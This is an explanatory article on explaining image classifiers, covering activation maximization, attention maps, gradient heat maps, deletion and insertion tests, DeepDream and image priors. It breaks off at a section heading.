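# Activation maximization and attention maps as explanations of image classifiers

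## What image classifiers compute and what the two explanations show

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as goldfish, school bus or volcano. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using labelled photographs. ImageNet, which most of the research below uses, has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. Finding out why a network gave an answer is much harder than reading the answer, because the weights come with no description of what they do.

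Activation maximization and attention maps both try to explain why an image classifier produces a given output. Activation maximization searches for an image that makes a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. An attention map shades the regions of a photograph from which a transformer, one type of network, collected information. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, name two dominant architectures in computer vision, the convolutional network and the vision transformer. Following a 224-by-224-pixel photograph through each architecture helps in judging either explanation.

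### The photograph in a convolutional network

Every pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, so the photograph enters the network as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) described a family of convolutional networks, the ResNets, which researchers still use as a reference point. The 50-layer version begins with 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 7 × 7 pixels × 3 colours, or 147 weights. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation. Each filter produces a 112 × 112 grid of responses, called a channel. A step called ReLU then replaces every negative response with zero. Without some such step, all the layers together would amount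 to one weighted sum, and adding layers would not let the network compute anything more.

Later filters take the previous layer's channels as input instead of colours. The grid shrinks as the number of channels grows, from 56 × 56 positions with 256 channels to 28 × 28 with 512, 14 × 14 with 1,024 and finally 7 × 7 with 2,048. Each position in the last grid corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square in the photograph, but the responses there depend on a much wider area.

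The ResNets also have skip connections. A block of layers computes a correction F(x) to its input x and outputs F(x) + x, so information can bypass the block unchanged. He and colleagues needed these connections for extra layers to improve accuracy. Their plain 34-layer network had a higher error rate on ImageNet than their plain 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%), but adding skip connections to the 34-layer network lowered its error rate to 25.0%.

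At the end the network averages each of the 2,048 channels over its 49 positions and forms 1,000 weighted sums of the averages. These sums are the logits, one raw score S(c) for each class c. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(c) = exp S(c) / Σₖ exp S(k)

If a classifier has only three classes, with logits of 5 for goldfish, 3 for carp and 1 for bus, softmax gives goldfish a probability of 87%. If the carp logit drops to 1, the goldfish probability rises to 96%, although the goldfish logit is unchanged. An explanation of one class's probability can therefore turn out to be an explanation of the other classes' logits. The online article *Feature Visualization* (2017) usefully distinguishes logits, as the evidence for each class, from probabilities, as the likelihood of each class given that evidence.

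An explanation can target any of these numbers. A "unit" is any such target, whether a neuron (one filter's response at one position), a whole channel, or a logit.

### The photograph in a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presents a vision transformer, which cuts the photograph into patches of 16 × 16 pixels instead of sliding filters over it. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels gives 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches. A learned matrix turns the 768 numbers in each patch into a vector, the patch's token, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. A 197th token, the class token, starts with no information from the photograph, and the network reads the class from it at the end.

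The tokens exchange information through attention. Learned matrices produce three shorter vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d for the length of a query, the whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The softmax part is a table of 197 × 197 attention weights. Each row belongs to one token and adds up to 1, and the token receives the sum of all the values, weighted by its row. If there were only three tokens and the scaled matches in a row were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which proposed transformers, originally for translation, introduced the formula. The paper suggests that long vectors produce large dot products, which push softmax into a range where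 training signals almost vanish, and it divides by √d to prevent this.

A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 heads per layer, with queries of length 64. The layer joins the heads' outputs, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the result to the old token through a skip connection. A small two-layer network, called a feed-forward layer, then processes each token separately, again with a skip connection. After 12 rounds of these steps, a final set of weighted sums converts the class token into logits, which softmax turns into probabilities.

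One photograph thus produces 12 × 12 × 197², or about 5.6 million, attention weights. A patch can also receive information from any other patch from the first layer onward, whereas a first-layer filter in ResNet-50 covers 7 × 7 pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers spread their weights over most of the image, while others concentrate them on nearby patches.

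### Gradients

Many explanation methods depend on the gradient of a score with respect to the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains this gradient by starting with a much simpler classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values. In that classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but for small changes to a particular photograph it behaves almost like a weighted sum, and the gradient gives the weights. If the gradient for one pixel's red value is 0.02, raising that value by one unit raises the score by roughly 0.02. The estimate can be badly off for large changes.

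Backpropagation computes all 150,528 slopes in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but an explanation keeps the weights fixed and treats the pixels as the variables. Simonyan and colleagues took the size of each slope, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and displayed the result as a heat map, an overlay that scores every pixel. They also used the slopes to alter an image step by step until a class score was high, which is called activation maximization.

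### A question about a unit and a question about a photograph

One paper contains both kinds of explanation and clearly distinguishes them. It states that the class image "is not specific to any particular image", while the heat map applies to one photograph and one class.

Activation maximization is used to study what a unit in an image classifier responds to in general. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares it to experiments from the 1950s in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from a single cell in its visual cortex. They found that the cell fired for a bar of light at a certain angle, which was the cell's preferred stimulus. Activation maximization generates a new image as the preferred stimulus for an artificial unit.

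An attention map is a heat map showing where in a particular photograph the classifier's information came from. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "goldfish". A synthesized image for the goldfish logit might be full of orange scales, but it would not show whether scales affected the label for this photograph. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) objected that synthesized images in general represent the model overall and do not explain individual predictions. An attention map is specific to the photograph but does not identify which features mattered. It might mark the upper left corner, and a viewer still could not tell whether the classifier used the colour, the scales or the water there.

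The two explanations also differ in resolution. Activation maximization can change each colour value of each pixel separately. An attention map of the photograph is a 14 × 14 grid of numbers, each covering 256 pixels. Attention rollout, which combines all the layers, produces a grid of the same size. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, usually with smoothing. The soft outlines in published overlays come from this enlargement and are not contours that the network traced.

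Researchers most often compare attention maps with heat maps from Grad-CAM and relevance propagation, neither of which requires attention weights. For Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradient of the class score over each channel of the last convolutional layer, add up the channels using these averages as weights, and set negative totals to zero. The result is also a coarse grid, 14 × 14 in the networks they started with, which they enlarge to the size of the image. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) describe relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the class score at the output and distributes it backward, layer by layer, in proportion to what each input contributed, keeping the total the same down to the pixels. Positive shares mark evidence for the class, and negative shares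 mark evidence against it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heat map that neatly covers the goldfish will seem like a good explanation to most people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Their paper is about language systems, but the same distinction applies to images.

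Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to show that an explanation can be useful to people without being faithful to the model. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who see the highlights make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Human approval doesn't prove faithfulness either, because someone who could judge whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg are just as wary of methods that look transparent by design, such as attention. Attention weights take part in the computation, which is a reason to test their faithfulness rather than assume it. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation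 simplifies, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model or kind of input.

Heat maps are still often judged against boxes that people draw around objects. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that if a classifier recognizes cars by the road beneath them, a map that marks the road is right but is counted as wrong because the road is outside the car's box. Boxes can also be lenient. On the ImageNet photographs that Nishankar and colleagues used, a randomly chosen point landed inside the object's box about 60% of the time. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined image classifiers trained using explanations, in a set-up with a planted shortcut, meaning a cue that accompanies the class without belonging to the object. Classifiers with more plausible heat maps did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut, nor did classifiers that behaved better necessarily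 have more plausible heat maps.

### The deletion and insertion tests

The usual way to evaluate a map without relying on human opinion is to alter the image. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed what became the standard form of two such tests. The deletion test removes pixels from highest score to lowest and records the class probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should drop sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-scored pixels first, so a large area is good.

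In a four-pixel example, pixels A and B show water, and C and D show a goldfish. A bad classifier computes its goldfish probability by adding 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for C and nothing for D. One heat map ranks the water pixels first (A, B, C, D), and the other ranks the goldfish pixels first (C, D, A, B).

| Deletion test | 0 removed | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
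| Water map | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fish map | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.59 |

People would prefer the fish map, but the deletion and insertion tests both correctly rank the water map higher. The insertion areas are 0.66 for water and 0.31 for fish.

This example is easy for the tests because each pixel contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind heat maps in general, though they do not necessarily endorse it. Suppose instead that A alone or B alone is enough for the full 0.9. Deleting A first then changes nothing, because B is still there. The ranking A, B, C, D gets a deletion area of 0.34 and the ranking A, C, B, D gets 0.56, but the insertion test gives both 0.79 and so cannot separate them. With real classifiers, the two tests can also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that deletion starts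 close to the original photograph and rewards sharply concentrated maps, whereas insertion from a black image starts far from it and rewards spread-out maps, and prefers deletion for that reason.

Deletion and insertion scores also depend on how pixels are removed. Petsiuk and colleagues paint deleted pixels a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they start from a blurred image, because an oval region with sharp edges on a plain background might pass for a balloon. Both methods give the classifier pictures unlike any in its training. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) calls both tests imperfect for this reason but still reports them. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues that such measures depend so much on arbitrary design choices that rankings of explanation methods are not trustworthy. Papers even differ on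 whether a higher or lower deletion score is better, so a score means very little without a description of the test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better in its version.

Both tests also track only one class at a time. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) notes that they do not measure whether a map distinguishes a class from a similar one, so a map for "goldfish" could score well by marking features that goldfish share with other fish. The tests work only on heat maps. A synthesized image does not rank a photograph's pixels for deletion, so activation maximization needs different tests.

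## How activation maximization builds an image

A simple way to learn what a unit responds to is to search a dataset for the pictures that excite it most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, found this unsatisfying. Someone has to decide how many of the top pictures to keep and work out what they have in common, and often only part of a picture causes the response. The search also has no need to stay inside the dataset, since any grid of pixel values is a candidate. Erhan and colleagues therefore restated the task as an optimization problem, which they named activation maximization:

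x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, h(x) is the unit's response to it, and "arg max" means the input at which the response is largest. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without a limit on the norm, there may be no largest response. If a unit computes a weighted sum, for example, doubling every pixel value doubles a positive response, so the response can grow indefinitely.

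The search itself is a loop called gradient ascent:

1. Fill the image with random pixel values.
2. Run the image forward through the network and record h(x).
3. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Add the gradient, multiplied by a small step size, to the image.
5. Rescale the image so that its norm is ρ again.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the response barely rises or after a set number of rounds.

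Erhan and colleagues set ρ to the average norm of the training images. They didn't force the pixel values into the range of real images, and doing so made the results worse when they tried it on pictures of digits. The output is therefore a pattern for display and may not be a possible photograph.

### A unit with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels and a unit computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, so its weights are w = (3, 4). Let the image's norm be fixed at 1 and the step size be 0.1. The unit's response to the starting image (1, 0) is 3. The gradient of a weighted sum is its weights, so the first step gives (1.3, 0.4), and rescaling to norm 1 gives about (0.956, 0.294).

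| Steps taken | Image | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 3.00 |
| 1 | (0.956, 0.294) | 4.04 |
| 2 | (0.875, 0.484) | 4.56 |
| 3 | (0.799, 0.601) | 4.80 |
| 5 | (0.696, 0.718) | 4.96 |
| Optimum | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.00 |

A weighted sum equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights w and the image x. Both norms are constant here, so the response is largest when the image points in the same direction as the weights. Dividing the weights (3, 4) by their length of 5 gives the optimal image, (0.6, 0.8).

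A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, so activation maximization returns the unit's own filter, apart from a possible difference in contrast. This is a useful way to check the code, but the image reveals nothing that isn't already visible in the weights.

The method becomes useful from the second layer on, where a unit has no single filter over the pixels. Erhan and colleagues give the example of a unit that adds up first-layer responses after each has passed through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. The unit's gradient is a weighted sum of the first-layer filters, with each filter weighted by its connection to the unit and the slope of its sigmoid at the current image. These slopes change with the image, so the search has to recompute its direction at every step. An older shortcut added up the first-layer filters with fixed weights. In the 2009 comparison,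 it seemed to recover only parts of the features that activation maximization found, and less sharply.

### Units that ReLU has silenced

A ReLU can prevent the loop from ever changing the image. For example, if a ReLU follows the two-pixel unit and the starting image is (−1, 0), the weighted sum is −3 and the unit outputs 0. A slight change to either pixel leaves the sum negative and the output at 0, so both slopes are 0 and step 4 adds nothing to the image.

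One remedy is to maximize the sum before the ReLU. The gradient is then (3, 4) again, and two steps raise the sum from −3 to −0.62 and then to 1.77. Erhan and colleagues did the equivalent for their sigmoid units by defining a unit's activation as its total input.

This does not help with silent units in earlier layers, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by zero at every ReLU whose input is negative. Usually the gradient can still reach the pixels through enough other units. Lucid, the code library that accompanies *Feature Visualization*, includes a workaround for when it can't. *Source code for visual.redirect_relu* shows a version of it. During the first 16 rounds, if the ordinary gradient at a ReLU is zero everywhere, the code passes back a substitute gradient that pushes the negative inputs upward.

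### The 2009 experiment

Erhan and colleagues tried the loop on two types of network trained without labels. In a deep belief net, each layer learns to model the statistics of the layer below it. In a stacked denoising autoencoder, each layer learns by reconstructing clean inputs from corrupted copies. They trained the networks on either 2.5 million distorted versions of MNIST handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, or 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 × 12 pixels.

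For each unit in the second and third layers, they ran the loop from nine random images and kept the result with the highest response. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the maximum responses were similar. This surprised them because gradient ascent climbs to whatever peak is uphill from its starting point, and the response of a third-layer unit could easily have many peaks. They wrote that either they were "consistently lucky" or the responses tend to have one dominant peak.

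They then measured how strongly each unit's pattern activated the other units. Most patterns activated their own unit far more than the rest, so the search had found patterns specific to those units. Some third-layer patterns from the digit networks looked like pseudo-digits, and some units in the patch networks detected corners.

Erhan and colleagues also made the deep belief net generate inputs while they held one unit on. On digits, the generated images resembled training examples, whereas activation maximization produced something more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues suggested that the parts may represent the unit more accurately, because a generated digit also reflects the activity of all the other units.

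### Why today's classifiers may have many answers

In the 2009 paper, the search no longer converged to one optimum when the patches were 20 × 20 pixels, so we can't count on it to give a single answer. These patches have 400 pixel values each, compared with 144 for the smaller patches and 150,528 for the colour photograph in the previous section. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked because digits and tiny patches are simple, but they hoped that convolutional networks would make it work on large images too.

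Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) argue in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* that ReLU itself makes the search harder. They built toy problems in which the correct answer is a white image. One of them uses leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative inputs instead of replacing them with zero. For a single pixel x between −1 (black) and 1 (white), the response could be L(x) + L(−0.2x), where L multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 and leaves positive ones unchanged. White scores 0.98 and black scores 0.1. The slope at 0.5 is 0.98, so a search that starts there moves to white. But the slope at −0.5 is −0.1, so a search that starts there moves to black and stays there. In an image made of many such pixels, each one turns white or black depending on which side of zero it started on, so the result mostly reflects the random noise at the start.

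Linse and colleagues also maximized class outputs of a real network, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They left its forward calculation unchanged but computed the gradients as if its ReLUs were leaky. After 500 steps with no prior, the average response was about 330, compared with about 300 for ordinary gradients, so the usual loop had not reached the highest attainable response. The experiment does not show whether that loop was stuck on a lower peak or just slow, and a higher response does not guarantee a better picture. When they made the backward slope much too large, the image for "poncho" filled with animal faces.

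The image that activation maximization produces depends partly on the starting image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) sorted the roughly 1,300 training images of a class into ten clusters according to the responses they produced in a late layer of the network. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started activation maximization from each blurry average. For the same "bell pepper" unit, the results included one red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The "grocery store" unit produced both rows of fruit and a shop front.

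Random starts often converge to similar images, even in classifiers, according to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues. But the bell peppers show why this is weak evidence that only one kind of image excites the unit. Nine noise images may all lead to similar results even though quite different images also excite it. It is safer to vary the kind of starting image as well as the random numbers, and to display all the results.

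### Choosing what to maximize

The loop works for any number that the network computes from the image by steps with usable slopes. The main choices are these:

| Target | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One filter's response at one position |
| Channel | One filter's responses, summed over all positions |
| Layer | The squares of all responses in a layer, summed |
| Class | The logit, or the probability |
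| Direction | The similarity between a layer's responses and a chosen pattern of responses |

A neuron in a convolutional network depends on a limited area of the image, so pixels outside that area have a gradient of zero. A channel's total activation increases wherever its pattern appears, so maximizing it can spread copies of the pattern over the whole image. *Feature Visualization* used channels for most of its pictures.

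A vision transformer has no channels of this kind, so researchers need a substitute. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) combines the values at one position in the token vectors, say the 200th, across all tokens. It applies the same loop to a vision transformer and three convolutional networks, with 1,000 steps per image.

Recent work often maximizes the response of a combination of units. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximizes the similarity between a layer's responses and a direction for a concept such as "boat" or "horse". *SALVE* (2025) targets features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a layer's responses using a few active features at a time. Both start from random images and keep the loop essentially the same.

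### Class images: the logit or the probability

Simonyan and colleagues brought activation maximization to ImageNet classifiers in 2013. Since their network had learned from labels, they knew which output belonged to which class. With unlabelled training, researchers had needed a separate set of labelled images to find the right unit. Simonyan and colleagues maximized

S(c) − λ‖x‖²

where S(c) is the logit of class c. The second term replaces the fixed norm with a penalty on large pixel values, and λ sets its strength. For the two-pixel unit this makes little difference, because the maximum lies at w/(2λ), and with λ = 2.5 that is (0.6, 0.8) again. They started from an image of zeros instead of noise. Their network took inputs from which they had subtracted the average training image, so zeros stood for that average, and they added it back at the end.

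Simonyan and colleagues maximized the logit because the probability also depends on the other classes. In the earlier example with logits of 5 for goldfish, 3 for carp and 1 for bus, raising the goldfish logit by a small amount δ raises the goldfish probability by about 0.115δ, and lowering the carp logit by δ raises the goldfish probability by about 0.102δ. A search that maximized the probability would therefore gain almost as much from removing signs of carp as from adding signs of goldfish. They also tried maximizing the probability and got images in which little stood out.

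Another possible explanation for those poor images is that the gradient of a probability is multiplied by the probability itself, as the 2019 survey points out. If 1,000 classes start out equally likely, the multiplier is 0.001, so the first steps are tiny. Maximizing the logarithm of the probability removes the multiplier, and Nguyen and colleagues report that this works well. *Feature Visualization* found no improvement from an equivalent trick, but it used Adam, an optimizer that largely evens out differences in gradient size, so the multiplier may have done little harm there. The question is still open, but the logit is the safer default when the priors are weak.

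Maximizing a logit has a drawback too, because it doesn't stop the logits of other classes from rising. An image that maximizes "hartebeest" is likely to raise the logit for "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike. Some of the "grocery store" images described above scored higher as "custard apple" or "fig". To find what distinguishes two similar classes, researchers can maximize one logit while minimizing the other.

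An image synthesized for a class can reveal a mistake that doesn't show up in accuracy figures. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) synthesized images for "dumbbell" and found muscular arms attached to the weights. They guessed that the training images had never shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. The synthesized images suggest that arms raise the network's dumbbell score, but measuring how often they change its answer would require a test on photographs.

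### DeepDream: the same loop from a photograph

*Inceptionism* became famous for images in which clouds turn into birds and dogs. The technique, soon known as DeepDream, is activation maximization with a photograph as the starting point and a whole layer as the target. Google's notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* runs the photograph through the network up to a chosen layer, then adjusts the photograph to maximize the combined size of that layer's responses. The objective's slope with respect to each response is proportional to that response, so a response of 2 gets four times the push of a response of 0.5, and a response of 0 gets none. If part of a cloud weakly excites bird-related units, the first step makes that part slightly more birdlike, which strengthens the responses and makes the next push larger.

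The notebook starts from a picture of the sky and takes ten steps at each of four image sizes, from small to large. On average, a step changes a pixel value by 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a more recent tutorial, starts from a photograph of a labrador and maximizes the average response of two layers. It doesn't square the responses, so strong ones get no extra weight.

What appears depends on the chosen layer and on the photograph. Lower layers add strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers add eyes, faces or whole animals. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, while birds and insects appeared among leaves. They also started from noise, so that the picture would come from the network alone. DeepDream gives a rough impression of what a layer detects, but it doesn't explain the photograph's label, because the objective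 contains no class.

When the search starts from a photograph and targets a class, the picture can look almost unchanged but get a different label from the network. In an example from the 2019 survey, the network labels a picture of a school bus "ostrich" after the search. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. A related problem occurs when the search starts from noise and has no prior. In the survey's example, maximizing the "bell pepper" output produced fine-grained static that the network classified as a bell pepper, although a person could see no pepper in it.

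## Constraints that make the images recognizable

Activation maximization searches for an image that maximizes a unit's response, but doesn't require the image to resemble a photograph. The method can therefore work as specified and still return static that the network labels "bell pepper". To make the images recognizable, researchers add constraints called priors, which range from mild penalties on pixel values to image generators that produce only realistic pictures. Stronger priors usually give more recognizable images, but they also make it harder to tell whether a detail came from the unit or from the prior.

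### Why the search ends in static

A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 150,528 colour values, so tiny changes to them can add up to a large change in a logit. Suppose the logit's slope with respect to each value is either 0.01 or −0.01, with the signs finely mixed across the image. Brightening the whole image by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, barely changes the logit because the effects cancel. Moving each value by 0.01 in the direction of its own slope raises the logit by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. This change looks like faint static, and gradient ascent makes this kind of change at every step.

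The network's layout tends to add a fine checkerboard pattern to the gradient. The first filters of ResNet-50 are seven pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so the pixels in a row lie alternately under four filter positions and under three. In two dimensions, a pixel lies under 16, 12 or 9 positions, and backpropagation sums the gradients from all of them. *Feature Visualization* identifies such checkerboards, which pooling layers also produce, as an important part of the cause of the noise, but says that the noise is not fully understood.

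An adversarial example comes from the same arithmetic, starting from a photograph. The static is also less common in networks that resist adversarial changes, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. The static therefore reveals something true about a network, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what the unit responds to in photographs. Adding a prior makes the method address that question instead.

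### Penalties, blur and random shifts

The weakest priors subtract a penalty R(x) from the response, so the loop maximizes h(x) − λR(x). One example is the norm penalty from the previous section, which prevents extreme pixel values but does not constrain their arrangement, since shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves its norm unchanged.

Total variation penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. The pixel rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) have equal norms, but the squared differences between neighbours add up to 1 in the first row and 3 in the second. If a unit responds with 4 to the first, smoother row and 5 to the second, striped one, subtracting the penalty with λ = 1 leaves the smooth row ahead, 3 to 2. With λ = 0.25, the striped row scores higher, 4.25 to 3.75. The result depends on λ, which the researcher picks, often by looking at the pictures.

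Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* why "prior" is the right word for such a penalty. Maximizing h(x) − λR(x) gives the same image as finding the peak of a probability distribution proportional to exp h(x) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor does not depend on the network. In the example with λ = 1, it makes the smooth row e² (about 7.4) times as probable as the striped one before the unit has any influence.

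Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, from broad to fine, and blurring weakens the fine ones most. If each blur keeps 99% of a broad wave and 50% of a fine one, ten blurs keep about 90% of the first and 0.1% of the second. Real edges also consist partly of fine waves, so blurring and total variation both soften them. Some researchers replace the blur with a filter that preserves edges. Others blur the gradient instead of the image, which lets fine detail build up if the gradient keeps adding it over many steps.

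With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, so the search favours images that excite the unit on average over all these versions. For example, a unit with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) has a response of 4 to the striped image that matches it. After the image shifts by one pixel, with the last pixel moving to the front, the response is −4, so the average is 0. For a unit with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and its own matching image, the two responses are 4 and 0, so this broader pattern keeps half its original response on average. In *Feature Visualization*, each step included two random shifts of up to 16 and 8 pixels, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and resizing of up to 5%.

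These remedies are still in use. *Probing the Probes* found that activation maximization without them often produced artifacts like those in adversarial examples, and it adopted the 2017 transformations. *SALVE* combines the norm penalty, total variation and random transformations.

None of these priors prevents repetition. A step that raises the "ostrich" response can strengthen the ostrich already in the image or start another one, and the gradient mixes the two, often producing several ostrich heads and no body. In their work on images of bell peppers and grocery stores, Nguyen and colleagues first used heavy smoothing to get one blurry object in the middle, then sharpened it by updating the central pixels more often than the edges. This reduced the repetition but built in the assumption that a picture has one object at its centre.

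### Optimizing waves instead of pixels

*Feature Visualization* went further by adjusting the waves directly during the search. The search stores a coefficient for each wave, multiplies it by a fixed scaling factor that is larger for broad waves, and adds up the waves to get the image. With plain gradient ascent, the scaling factor applies first to the coefficient's gradient and again when the coefficient is used to build the image. A broad wave with a factor of 10 therefore grows 100 times as fast as a fine wave with a factor of 1 if the image's gradient is the same for both. The method also separates the colours, because red, green and blue values rise and fall together in photographs.

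Preconditioning the gradient changes which peaks the search reaches in a reasonable time, but it isn't clearly a prior, because it excludes no image and leaves the highest peak where it was. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether it only speeds up the search. The images kept improving even after very many steps, which suggests the search hadn't finished. But preconditioning also reduced fine noise when every other constraint was off, so it may act as a constraint itself.

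The fine waves come back in deeper networks. Fel and colleagues used this method with a vision transformer to synthesize ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and found that the images had much more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. They didn't find this excess in older networks such as VGG, and they report that adding transformations didn't solve the problem in modern ones.

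MACO replaces the preference for broad waves with a fixed magnitude for each wave. A wave's magnitude is its contrast, and its phase determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO sets each magnitude to its average over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and the search changes only the phases. An edge appears where the bands of many waves line up, so it depends on their phases. The choice to optimize phase is based on experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimize and removes the need for λ. MACO keeps two transformations, added noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

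Fel and colleagues also measured how much the constraints lower the class logit. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the full method reached an average logit of 5.1. Without the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas, the logit rose to 11.7, but the images were less like real photographs. Their FID, a standard measure of distance from real images, rose from 211 to 325. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, report a similar result in a model that predicts brain activity. Images optimized for a face-selective region produced a predicted response about four times as high as a photograph of a face did.

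Fixing the magnitude also limits MACO, because every image has the same overall amount of fine detail, whether the unit responds to chainlink fences or to clear sky. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images, for instance to reveal a spurious feature, and that realism does not guarantee a good explanation. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still uses MACO to visualize the neurons that contribute to a prediction.

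### Searching the input of an image generator

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, kept both the generator G and the classifier fixed and searched for the best code y:

y* = arg max h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The gradient passes from the unit back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. The search can reach only images that the generator can produce. Earlier work had trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from the responses of a late layer of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The training rewarded images that matched the original in pixels and features and that a third network could not distinguish from real photographs. Codes from late layers produced coherent objects, whereas codes from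 convolutional layers produced repeated fragments.

The images were the most realistic of their time, but some of their content may come from the prior rather than the classifier, which is the main objection to strong priors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if a synthesized "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. That inference works well for a search over unconstrained pixels, but a generator trained on photographs may draw grass simply because lawn mowers usually stand on it. *Feature Visualization* also notes that learned priors give the most photorealistic results but may leave it unclear what came from the model and what came from the prior.

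Nguyen and colleagues tested the objection by changing the classifiers and keeping the same generator. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. The first network's altered photographs had shuffled quarters, the second's had swapped colour channels, and the third's were blurred. The generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail for the altered classes, but often produced coherent objects in natural colours for the ordinary ones.

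This is good evidence that the structure and colours do not come from the generator alone, but the alterations were crude and the comparison was by eye. It also doesn't settle whether the grass comes from the generator or the classifier, because both learned the same association from the same photographs. The images got worse as the classifier became less like CaffeNet, and were worst for ResNet-50, so a poor image could reflect a mismatch between the classifier and the generator. The researchers also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures, after finding no correlation between how strongly an image excited its unit and how recognizable it was.

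### Several images for one unit

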